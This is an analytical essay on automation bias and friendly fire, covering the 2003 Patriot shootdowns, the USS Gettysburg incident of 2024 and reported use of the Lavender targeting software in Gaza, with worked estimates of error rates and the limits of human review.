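Two days after the Tornado loss, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, SpaceNews reported. The F-16 fired on the battery's radar, but nobody died. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the battery was mistaken for an enemy surface-to-air missile system.

Neither account describes the pilot's display, the checks available to him or how much time he had. The failed safeguard was the identification of friendly ground units from the air. IFF could not provide that identification because it identifies aircraft, not ground radars.

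### Two fratricides in eleven engagements

American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements during the invasion. Nine successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18 percent were fratricides. This count excludes the F-16 incident because the Patriot battery did not fire.

Eleven engagements are too few for a precise fratricide rate. A standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 percent to 52 percent, and even that range assumes the engagements were independent and alike. They were not alike, because units changed their procedures after the first loss and the two fratricides had different causes. Two fratricides in eleven engagements show that the problem was serious, but we can't use that rate to predict the share of fratricides in another war.

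The risk to a friendly aircraft on each sortie was far lower than 18 percent. The Defense Science Board, which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties during the campaign, according to SpaceNews, so two losses are about one in 20,000 sorties. On the example scale in the safety standard, that rate is "remote", which makes a deadly hazard Serious, while two in eleven engagements is "frequent", which makes the same hazard High.

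The share of fratricides also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Patriot had intercepted ninety Iraqi missiles and hit the same two aircraft, the share would have been about 2 percent, but the same number of airmen would have died. In the actual campaign, the coalition flew more than 4,500 sorties for each ballistic missile that Iraq launched. The board estimated that the Patriot units, of which there were over 60, had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. With that many opportunities, even a very rare error was likely to occur.

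### What the official inquiries found

Both official inquiries blamed many factors. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the Tornado loss, though the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft while following its self-defence rules. The British inquiry listed contributing factors that included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the missing data link, both sides' IFF arrangements and the aircraft's route. It found no fault with the soldiers who operated the battery.

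The British recommendations focused on what Britain controlled. The inquiry called for more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and for closer coordination of airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command also recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after takeoff and adding a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence over the whole campaign a "substantial success". But it concluded that the system had too much autonomy for skies full of friendly aircraft, that operators needed more control over engagements, and that IFF had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed the IFF problem, and board members were "puzzled" that nobody had corrected it. A spokesman for Raytheon, which builds Patriot, said the report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. He may have been right about the Tornado,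 which met the written criteria for an anti-radiation missile, but those criteria were dangerous in that airspace.

### Hawley's research on the crews

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the human side of the shootdowns. He worried about a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

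Vane described the vigilance problem as almost a full day of boredom followed by a minute of panic. A person who watches a system that is nearly always right has little to do, loses track of the situation, and then has only seconds to understand it again. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes this as a change of job, from operating a weapon to supervising a machine that operates it. Supervision needs different skills, and the paper argues that system designers often have only a vague idea of what the supervisor should do.

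Training made this worse. The Army's own board criticised the training for its "rote drills", and Hawley found that crews gained confidence by mastering routines that did not prepare them for unusual situations. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had reduced operator training and crew experience, and it often put inexperienced people in key positions.

The Army already had results from a series of operational tests showing that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information did not reach training or procedures. The Army still taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Because the crews did as they were taught, Hawley places most of the responsibility with designers, testers, trainers and commanders.

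His best-known claim is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. A safety engineer who accepted this would assume in the hazard log that such a crew catches none of the system's errors, even if the official procedure required an operator's approval.

Both shootdowns fit the claim, but they are cases in which the safeguards failed. Nobody has published a count of the false tracks that crews recognised and refused to engage, so the catch rate could be low without being zero. The Tornado shootdown is also weak evidence about training, because a better-trained crew would still have lacked Mode 1 codes and a data link. They could have caught the software's error only by recognising the flight path.

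Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be, so he is less optimistic than his claim might suggest. In a 2006 Army test, after changes to the software and the command post, he still found simulated fratricides "all-too-frequent". Training for the test had gone badly, so the fratricides could reflect either poor preparation or a task that people do poorly even with good training. The experiments described later test human supervision under more controlled conditions.

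The Army now has crews practise situations like those of 2003 and teaches them to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer and that crews still changed jobs too soon to become expert. The Air Force imposed the most drastic safeguard after the F/A-18 loss, when it barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific permission. Patriot units launched no more missiles in the campaign. Getting permission would probably have taken too long against ballistic missiles, but there were no more to intercept, so the restriction was never tested against them.

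### Who controlled what in the Tornado loss

Hawley's findings explain much about the crew, but others made many of the decisions that endangered the Tornado. McCarthy's thesis analyses these decisions with STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who supervised the thesis, developed STAMP as an alternative to explaining accidents as a chain of failures.

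STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Each controller, whether a person, an organisation or a computer, has limits to enforce. It sends instructions to the level below, receives feedback and acts on its model of what is happening. Accidents often occur when that model is wrong. An analyst asks which instruction was missing, unsafe, mistimed or ignored, and why the controller's choice seemed reasonable at the time.

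McCarthy starts with three hazards: a friendly aircraft is within range, nobody identifies it correctly, and the battery engages it. The first is unavoidable if missiles and aircraft have to operate in the same area. He then examines the chain of command, from the battery up to the combined headquarters in Qatar. The table summarizes his analysis of the levels whose beliefs he describes.

| Controller | What it controlled | What it believed | Missing feedback |
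|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew | The decision to fire | A missile was attacking, and Mode 4 would identify any friendly aircraft | Mode 1 replies and the wider air picture |
| Tornado crew | The flight path and IFF switches | Their IFF was working | A cockpit warning of the power fault |
| Patriot battalion headquarters | The battery's codes, criteria and permission to operate without a data link | Possibly that IFF would be enough | A data link to the battery |
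| RAF air wing | Maintenance and checks before takeoff | The ground check was sufficient, and the crew would learn of later faults | A report that the aircraft was not answering IFF queries in flight |
| Combined headquarters | Policies on IFF and shared airspace | Ground checks would keep IFF reliable | Results of checks during missions |

All five controllers relied on the same IFF system. One undetected fault in the aircraft therefore weakened the crew's decision, the battalion's oversight and the air wing's checks, even though these appeared to be separate barriers. A list of failed components would include the power supply and the missing codes, but it could easily omit this shared dependence.

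The analysis also finds causes outside the battery. The air command's approach procedures did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries, so the Tornado looked like a threat even though it followed the rules for speed and height. Headquarters had let the battery operate without a data link because troops at Camp Doha needed protection from Iraqi missiles. McCarthy's recommendations include IFF checks during flight, approach routes that account for nearby missile batteries, and classification criteria limited to the threats expected in the area.

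McCarthy based his STAMP analysis mainly on published summaries of the British and American inquiries, and he inferred some of the beliefs it describes. For example, he says only that the battalion may have thought IFF would be enough. STAMP also does not estimate how much each flaw contributed, so a programme would still need other data to put a probability in its hazard log.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

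Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare Patriot with Aegis, the U.S. Navy's air-defence system. Both can identify tracks, recommend engagements and fire without a person's approval. According to the report, the Army and the Navy used the two systems very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy's training and staffing favoured human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify each track on an Aegis ship, and a Navy manual from 1991 warned them that IFF equipment could malfunction.

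The Navy's approach did not prevent the cruiser USS Vincennes from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They conclude that organisations strongly influence how people use automation, and that favouring either the human or the machine carries risks.

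That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison does not show that organisation mattered more than the machine, because the two systems also differ in ways that affect safety. Aegis crews can switch on separate automatic functions for IFF queries, identification and engagement. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence it. An Aegis ship also has a full combat information centre, while two people in a van ran a Patriot battery's engagements. Staffing is partly an organisational choice, but it also depends on the weapon's design and size.

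The comparison has no common measure of risk either. It sets one Navy shootdown in 1988 against the Army's incidents in 2003, without counting how many aircraft each system observed or how many engagements it evaluated. USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down an American fighter in 2024, so the Navy's record is now less reassuring. The report and Hawley also partly disagree about the Patriot cases. According to the report, some crews were in semi-automatic mode and confirmed a wrong classification, while Hawley says the batteries involved in the F/A-18 loss were in automatic mode. The British account of a crew deciding to fire at the Tornado fits semi-automatic mode, so the report and Hawley may both be right about different incidents.

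The Navy manual shows why scepticism about a machine is not enough. It advised sailors who received no IFF reply to get as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact, or to assume it was an enemy if time was short. A crew following that rule could have recognised that IFF was unreliable and still fired at the Tornado.

The strongest evidence that organisation mattered comes from Patriot alone. The Army's decisions about data links, training and launcher settings affected both shootdowns, and the Army could have changed them without redesigning the weapon. The machine's broad criteria, false track and all-or-nothing mode were also necessary to what happened. The evidence supports fixing both the organisational and the technical problems, and gives no good reason to rank one above the other.

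### What carries over to machine learning

A learned classifier can cause the same problem in crowded airspace even if it rarely errs. If it examines thousands of friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, a low false-alarm rate can still make a large share of its warnings wrong. Reviewers also need evidence that the model has not already used. An analyst who checks a target against the same phone data that led the software to propose it is in much the same position as the Patriot crew whose IFF query went unanswered.

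Some of the remedies are harder to apply to a learned model. Engineers could have narrowed Patriot's written criteria to suit Iraq, but a learned model has no written criteria to edit. Retraining it to correct one error could also change how it classifies other objects, so engineers would need to retest it on those objects.

Crews would still need to be tested even if the software were more accurate. According to Hawley, developers had looked to artificial intelligence, among other technical fixes, to improve Patriot's classifications. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the remaining errors but never tested this assumption.

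## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18F that was about to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Both airmen ejected and survived. The cruiser then fired at a second F/A-18F and narrowly missed. The equipment Gettysburg used to recognise friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. The shootdown happened despite the Navy's reputation for using Aegis, its air-defence system, with more human judgement than the Army used Patriot. Gettysburg was also the most advanced ship of its class in service, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A*.

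The Navy published its heavily redacted, 152-page command investigation on 4 December 2025. Investigators described faults in IFF, data links and ordinary ship's software, and nothing in their published findings suggests that machine learning was involved.

### The night of the strike

The Truman strike group entered the Red Sea on 14 December to protect shipping from the Houthi movement in Yemen. Gettysburg, which directed the group's defence against aircraft and missiles, rejoined it on 18 December after a long separation. The timeline below combines accounts from Air Force Times and *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer. Both draw on the redacted investigation. Times are in UTC, so the shootdown falls late on 21 December.

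| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:15 p.m. | Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft share positions and identities. The link returns just after 9 p.m. |
| 6:17 p.m. | Truman's strike aircraft leave for Yemen |
| 8:03 p.m. | The strike aircraft have released their weapons and turn back. An E-2D Hawkeye radar plane tracks eight more incoming threats, and commanders assign some of the jets to defend the ships |
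| Later | The strike aircraft land. Two defensive patrols, their tankers and the Hawkeye stay up |
| 11:23 p.m. | Gettysburg detects two approaching tracks |
| 11:24 p.m. | Gettysburg announces by radio that it is engaging the first track, and fires |
| About 40 seconds later | Gettysburg fires at the second track |
| 11:25 p.m. | The strike group's lawyer sees friendly symbols on a supposed missile. A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
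| Next five minutes | The battle watch captain, who follows the fighting for the admiral, gives no order to cease fire |

Air Force Times puts both launches between 11:25 and 11:26, about a minute later than Shukla does. Either way, the cruiser's crew had only a minute or two between detecting the tracks and firing.

The first jet was a tanker, descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots. Its crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a drone until it turned towards them. The second jet was about five nautical miles behind. Its crew considered ejecting, but the pilot accelerated and they stayed with the aircraft. The missile burned out and passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet, which landed safely on the carrier. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

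### How two returning jets became missiles

The hazard was an IFF system that failed intermittently. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven faults a day in Mode 5, the encrypted IFF mode that American forces now use. In the last five hours before the shootdown, the system failed and the crew reset it five times. Sailors told investigators that old IFF data stayed on the screen and that Mode 5 replies sometimes did not appear, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. An intermittent fault can mislead operators more than a complete outage. If some aircraft still return valid replies, an operator can reasonably think that the system works and that an aircraft that doesn't reply is suspicious.

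Gettysburg's crew also had a poor understanding of which aircraft should be in the air. They had no part in planning the strike and had only a few printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defensive patrols. The captain was surprised when commanders reassigned strike jets to air defence, and he called his superiors to raise concerns. By the time the last patrols were returning, people on the ship believed that every friendly aircraft had landed.

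A new watch, which did not know that the IFF was faulty, then took over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. At about the same time, the Hawkeye's radar malfunctioned, and the crew reduced the ship's own radar coverage until shortly before the engagements because a helicopter was coming in to land. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the two jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

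In the Tornado case, Patriot's software had wrongly classified the aircraft as a missile. Gettysburg's systems failed to identify the jets as friendly, but people decided that they were hostile. They were expecting missiles after hours of attacks, and they treated the lack of a friendly identification as evidence of a threat.

The ship may also have had a built-in safeguard that failed along with the IFF. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes that the ship automatically sends an IFF query before any missile launch and will not fire at a target that returns a valid Mode 5 reply. This safeguard cannot protect a friendly aircraft if the reply never reaches the weapon system.

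### Who knew that the jets were friendly

The people with the best evidence were outside the cruiser. The first jet had already checked in with the controllers who guide aircraft onto Truman. The lawyer had seen the friendly symbols. Eyer, who wrote before the Navy published its findings and relied on unnamed sources, adds that someone on the carrier called the jet friendly over the air-defence radio circuit but did not persist.

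He also describes contrary evidence on the cruiser. One operator had received a valid IFF reply from the first jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. Another identified the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. The message got stuck in the computer system. These details are less certain than the lawyer's observation.

The second shot went ahead partly because the strike group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander may act unless a superior objects. Gettysburg therefore did not need approval to fire. To stop the second shot, anyone who thought the target was friendly had to warn the cruiser's captain within the roughly 40 seconds between launches. The crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and there was confusion about what the ship was shooting at.

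Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not use "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up until someone listens. They also found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Their argument is stronger for the hours before the first launch, when the crew was resetting the IFF and the captain was already worried about the plan, than for the second shot, because forty seconds is very little time for staff on another ship to recognise a mistake and stop it. The five minutes that then passed without a cease-fire order could not have affected the second missile, but they left the third Super Hornet at risk.

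Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). Whether this was automation bias depends on what each person knew. The term fits an operator who had seen a valid reply and then accepted the "unknown" label, but it fits the captain less well because much of the contrary evidence never reached him.

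### What a live hazard log would have required

The American safety standard requires a programme office to obtain a new acceptance when a risk increases. The rule does not bind ship captains, but a strike group could apply it to its own written decisions about ships with known faults.

An invented example shows how the grade could change. Suppose the log's estimate was based on IFF being unreliable 1 percent of the time, and the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft during a deployment was put at 0.0005. That probability is "remote", which makes a fatal mishap a Serious risk. If each of the five failures that evening lasted ten minutes, IFF was unreliable for 50 minutes out of 300, or 17 percent of the time. If the faults continued and the risk rose in proportion, the chance would be about 0.008, which is "occasional" and makes the risk High. Failures of two minutes each would also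 have made it High.

| Known problem | What a live log would call for | What the ship and strike group did |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven IFF faults a day | Reopen the entry, raise the probability and inform every unit that relies on the ship | The crew recorded the faults. Standing orders required working IFF, but the strike group left the problem largely unaddressed |
| Five more failures in five hours | Reassess the risk before the ship continues to direct air defence, and warn each new watch | The crew reset the system without reporting the failures upward. The new watch did not know |
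| Repeated losses of Link 16 | Stop counting the link as a dependable second check on identity | The ship reported the loss at 6:15 p.m., but people later assumed that both the link and IFF were working |
| Reduced radar coverage during a helicopter landing | Arrange cover from another ship, or restrict firing until operators have identified the tracks again | The landing went ahead as the jets returned, and nobody warned the helicopter crew about the launches |

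Shukla writes that the strike group's leaders did not know about the cruiser's IFF problems. But according to a Business Insider report reposted by Ubiratã Online, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system, including identification problems, early in the deployment. Someone in the Navy therefore had reason to reopen the entry weeks before the shootdown.

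The standard does not prescribe a particular limit on use. One option was to have another ship with working IFF direct air defence, if the group had one. Another was to require a voice check with the carrier before firing at anything near its landing path. A missile aimed at the carrier could arrive from the same direction, so the check would delay firing by seconds when the group had the least time to spare. A commander could reasonably reject that limit, provided someone with the authority to accept the extra risk had signed for it.

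Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, came close to describing this missing step. He wrote that, as fleet commander, he had failed to assess the cumulative risk from the group's equipment problems and limited proficiency. He believed a better assessment would have led people to ask more questions and support the group more effectively.

### Crew training and faulty software

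U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public statement, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives three contributing causes: too little training together, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. Good evidence supports the first. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Before the deployment, a shortage of supply tankers had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days.

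The statement does not mention faulty equipment in this incident, but investigators cited the condition of the cruiser's IFF and data links when they judged the captain's decision to fire. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown. Software defects belong in a hazard log even if they do not count as mechanical failures.

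Navy officials were more open about the equipment when they spoke to reporters, saying that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives and set up an office to incorporate lessons from mishaps into future training. In the Red Sea, according to Shukla, the strike group sharply reduced flying, tightened its missile-defence procedures and reassessed its equipment. But investigators found that some aircrew had shared accounts of the incident because they saw no action to prevent another one.

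Eyer thought the ship's training was poor, but he criticizes the Navy for tending to blame a captain when the causes go well beyond his ship. He claims that the Navy rushed the Aegis software into service and did not tell the crew about faults that delayed IFF, electronic-warfare and Link 16 messages. The officials' comments support his account of a software problem, but they do not confirm that the Navy rushed the software or withheld information about its faults. Ding (2024) argues more generally that military accidents can originate in software development long before a battle.

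Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", partly because he could have understood and reduced the equipment and training problems. That criticism is fair for faults recorded in his own ship's logbook, but less fair for any software defects the Navy had not disclosed to him. The press statement gives too little weight to equipment, since better teamwork might have prevented the shots but would not have repaired the IFF system.

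The captain left the ship on 30 January 2025 after finishing his tour, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over* (2025). Some reports describe him as "relieved", a word the Navy also uses for an ordinary handover. A senior official said the Navy had taken disciplinary or administrative action against those involved, but refused to publish the details.

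### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait in 2026

On 2 March 2026, friendly fire destroyed three U.S. Air Force F-15Es over Kuwait during the American and Israeli war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* reported that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ruled out enemy fire, although Iran claimed the shootdowns. U.S. Central Command attributed them to Kuwaiti forces. By September, the Congressional Research Service also listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga (2026) in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação*.

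The more specific account comes from unnamed sources, who told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. Reuters could not independently verify this, according to Newsbeast's *WSJ*. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* notes that Central Command declined to comment further. It is unclear whether the F-15Es' IFF transponders were switched on. A former fighter pilot argued that even silent transponders would not have justified attacking aircraft that showed no hostile intent.

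New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the F-15E losses to AI in its headline, but the article gives no evidence of AI involvement and acknowledges that the cause was unknown. No inquiry into the losses appears to have published findings. The Army investigation covered in ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026) concerns an Iranian attack on an American base in Kuwait the day before the F-15Es were lost.

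## Lavender and the review of targets in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used software called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The military denies central parts of the account. Unlike Patriot and Aegis, Lavender reportedly learned its criteria from examples. It also supported planned strikes, which in principle leave time to check each target.

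### What the officers described

According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the software analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave nearly everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender learned the characteristics of known operatives and looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population.

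Lavender's exact inputs are not public. The best clue is a 2021 book by the then commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, which describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. His examples of incriminating characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, though people fleeing bombardment also change phones and homes often.

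The officers said the software marked up to 37,000 people, depending on the rating threshold staff set. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the software's output for junior militants without examining the intelligence behind it. A senior officer called "B." said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was a man, which he could tell from the voice.

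A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, and the air force bombed the house. One source said the army permitted up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another said up to 15. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The officers said the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders.

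The officers' accounts do not fully agree on the timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, so most of it would have happened before the sample check. Another said that a few weeks into the war, staff began tracking everyone Lavender marked. The figure of 37,000 counts people marked, not people attacked, and nobody has published the number of strikes that began with a Lavender rating.

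### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that they do not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who might be one. They described Lavender as "simply a database" that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources and keep information on operatives up to date, and said it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions and the IDF's own additional restrictions.

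The IDF also rejected the claims about civilian deaths. It said its procedures call for an individual assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, not one assessment for a whole category. It said it chooses munitions based on the building and its surroundings. It described unguided bombs as standard equipment that trained pilots release using onboard aiming systems, and said the clear majority of its munitions were guided. It rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

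*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises a longer explanation that the military published in June 2024. The explanation also covers the Gospel, a program that recommends buildings and other objects rather than people. The military said that the Gospel directs analysts to objects that may be connected to armed groups, that analysts then investigate independently, and that an authorised officer must approve the target. It presented the technology as a way to improve intelligence and reduce mistakes.

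### How far the accounts conflict

Parts of both accounts can be true, because the IDF described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) finds the accounts partly consistent and raises the question of whether a second round of vetting followed the software's output. If it did, B. may have seen only the first round.

The accounts contradict each other on two points. The officers described fixed limits on civilian deaths for a whole category of targets, which the IDF denied. The IDF also denied using AI to predict who is a terrorist, but the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described something very similar in a 2023 lecture. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage, he said the machine found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and that staff ranked the results and set a threshold.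 He also stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture makes the denial of any predictive system hard to accept, but it doesn't show how carefully analysts reviewed the results during the war.

The claims about Lavender remain largely unsettled. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence suggests the Israeli military put speed over accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. In 2026 the documentary "Naza" presented further testimony from soldiers, but it is not independent confirmation because Yuval Abraham, who wrote the original report, co-directed it.

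*“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) describes Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers have confirmed examples of one class, here militants, and a large group of people whose status they do not know. If that description is right, the training data could not show how often the software wrongly marks civilians as militants, because nobody had confirmed who the civilians were. The sample check would then be the main evidence of the error rate.

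### What the sample check can show

A random sample of several hundred is large enough to give a useful estimate. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 wrongly listed, the error rate on the full list would plausibly lie between 7 and 14 percent. On a list of 37,000, that would be roughly 2,600 to 5,100 errors.

The 10 percent figure is the share of marked people whom Lavender marked wrongly. The share of civilians it marked is much smaller. If 3,700 of the 37,000 were errors, Lavender marked only about one in 600 of the Gaza residents it should not have marked, and a developer could truthfully describe it as more than 99.8 percent accurate on civilians. The 10 percent figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to attack the people on the list.

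The estimate depends on the standard that staff checked against. They reportedly looked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and civil defence. A source who had worked with the developers said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, some of them civil defence workers. If staff used the same loose definition of affiliation, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified targets. They could also have repeated the software's mistakes if they relied on the same phone records.

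A sample also describes the list at only one moment and one threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, staff attacked people with lower ratings. Suppose 10 percent of the first 10,000 people on a list are there by mistake, and a lower threshold adds another 10,000, of whom 30 percent are there by mistake. The error rate on the combined list is 20 percent. But if the air force has already attacked the first group, every new target comes from the second, where the error rate is 30 percent.

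Errors can also share a cause. A training set that treats civil defence workers as militants may lead the software to mark a whole department, and one wrongly attributed phone may lead it to mark several relatives. A random sample can still measure the error rate of a fixed list, but shared causes make that rate a poor guide to the next list. If errors were independent, a new batch of 1,000 targets with a 10 percent error rate would usually contain between 80 and 120 errors. If the batch were made up of 20 groups of 50 people, and each group had a 10 percent chance of being entirely wrong and was otherwise entirely right, the average would still be 100, but there would be a 12 percent chance of no errors and a 13 percent chance of 200 or more. A programme would therefore need to repeat the check whenever the data, the threshold or people's circumstances changed.

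Strike results could have corrected the estimate only if someone investigated who had died. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a hostile Turkish summary of a later +972 investigation, claims that the military recorded as terrorists all the people it killed after a Lavender marking. This summary is not enough to support the claim, but if it is true, wrong strikes would have appeared in the records as successes.

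### What a 20-second review could catch

The one strength of B.'s check was its new evidence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado relied on the same missing IFF reply as the software, but B. listened to the voice on the phone, which could show that a rating based on other data was wrong. It would reveal, for example, that a militant had given his phone to his wife.

Checking that a target is male would not reveal that a marked man had given his phone to his son or brother, and B. said that phones passed to other men caused most of the mistakes. Male police officers, male civil defence workers and men who share a militant's name would also pass the check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 marked people are errors. If half of those 100 are women, a perfect check removes 50 and lowers the error rate from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If only ten are women, which seems closer to the mistakes the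 officers described, the rate falls only to about 9 percent.

Spending 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds on the same question would therefore catch no more errors. A longer review would help only if the analyst also looked at other evidence, such as the man's job, who was using his phone and whether another source placed him in an armed unit.

It is also unclear whether B. showed automation bias by ignoring contrary evidence, since nobody required him to open it. A hazard log should credit the review only for the kinds of error it could detect, at a rate measured with deliberately inserted errors. On the American standard's example scale, a 10 percent chance of wrongly killing someone is "frequent" even when counted per target, which makes the risk High.

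### Three ways for civilians to die

The officers described three ways such a process can kill civilians, one of which is a wrong rating. Each requires different safeguards.

| Source of harm | What the officers reported | Place in a hazard log for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identification | Lavender marked civilians whose communications resembled those of militants | Yes, as a hazard of the rating software |
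| Right identification, wrong place or time | The target was not at home when the bomb fell, or someone else had his phone | Yes, if the log also covers the tracking software and the delay before the strike |
| Bystander deaths accepted in advance | The army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant | Mostly no. An error in the estimated number of people in the house would belong there |

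The sample check covered only errors in the ratings, not errors in locating people. If staff confirmed that a phone's owner belonged to Hamas, they would have counted the rating as correct, even if his brother was carrying the phone by the time of the strike. If 10 percent of the ratings were wrong and, for illustration, 5 percent of the people correctly marked were wrongly located, about 14.5 percent of strikes would miss their intended target.

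Deaths accepted in advance could far outnumber those caused by both kinds of error. One officer gave the example of a house containing one militant and ten civilians. With a 10 percent error rate, 100 such strikes would kill ten civilians whom the software had wrongly marked and 1,000 others. Perfect identification would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 110 people, but 900 civilians would still die in the other 90 strikes.

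A hazard log for Lavender would therefore omit most of these deaths, because a commander had foreseen and accepted them. The software can still increase this harm by supplying more targets, so a safety assessment should record how many strikes it makes possible. Some errors in the civilian estimate belong in the log, because a commander who expects five deaths has not knowingly accepted fifteen. +972 reported that automated software miscounted the civilians in each household.

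### Precautions beyond the analyst

Much of the legal debate about decision support concerns the analyst's time and attention. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, asks what the law requires of the rest of the process. He illustrates this with Lavender as reported, without assuming the report is accurate.

He argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage where a civilian could become a target by mistake. If it covered only the decision that a factory is a military objective, an air force could lawfully undo careful work by bombing a similar-looking factory next door. His examples include NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, after planners mistook it for another building. On his reading, the duty covers these choices:

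1. **Who counts as a target.** People decide whether membership of a group makes someone a lawful target. The software normally plays no part in this decision.
2. **How to classify people.** If a slower human process makes fewer errors than the software, choosing it may itself be a precaution.
3. **Which characteristics to use.** Carrying munitions for an armed group can make someone a target. Changing phones cannot, and serves only as an indirect sign of membership. The developers must find out how often each combination of signs marks the wrong person.
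4. **Where to set the threshold.** A higher threshold spares more civilians but misses more militants. In Wolf's example, the strictest setting is wrong once in 100 times but misses half of the real targets.
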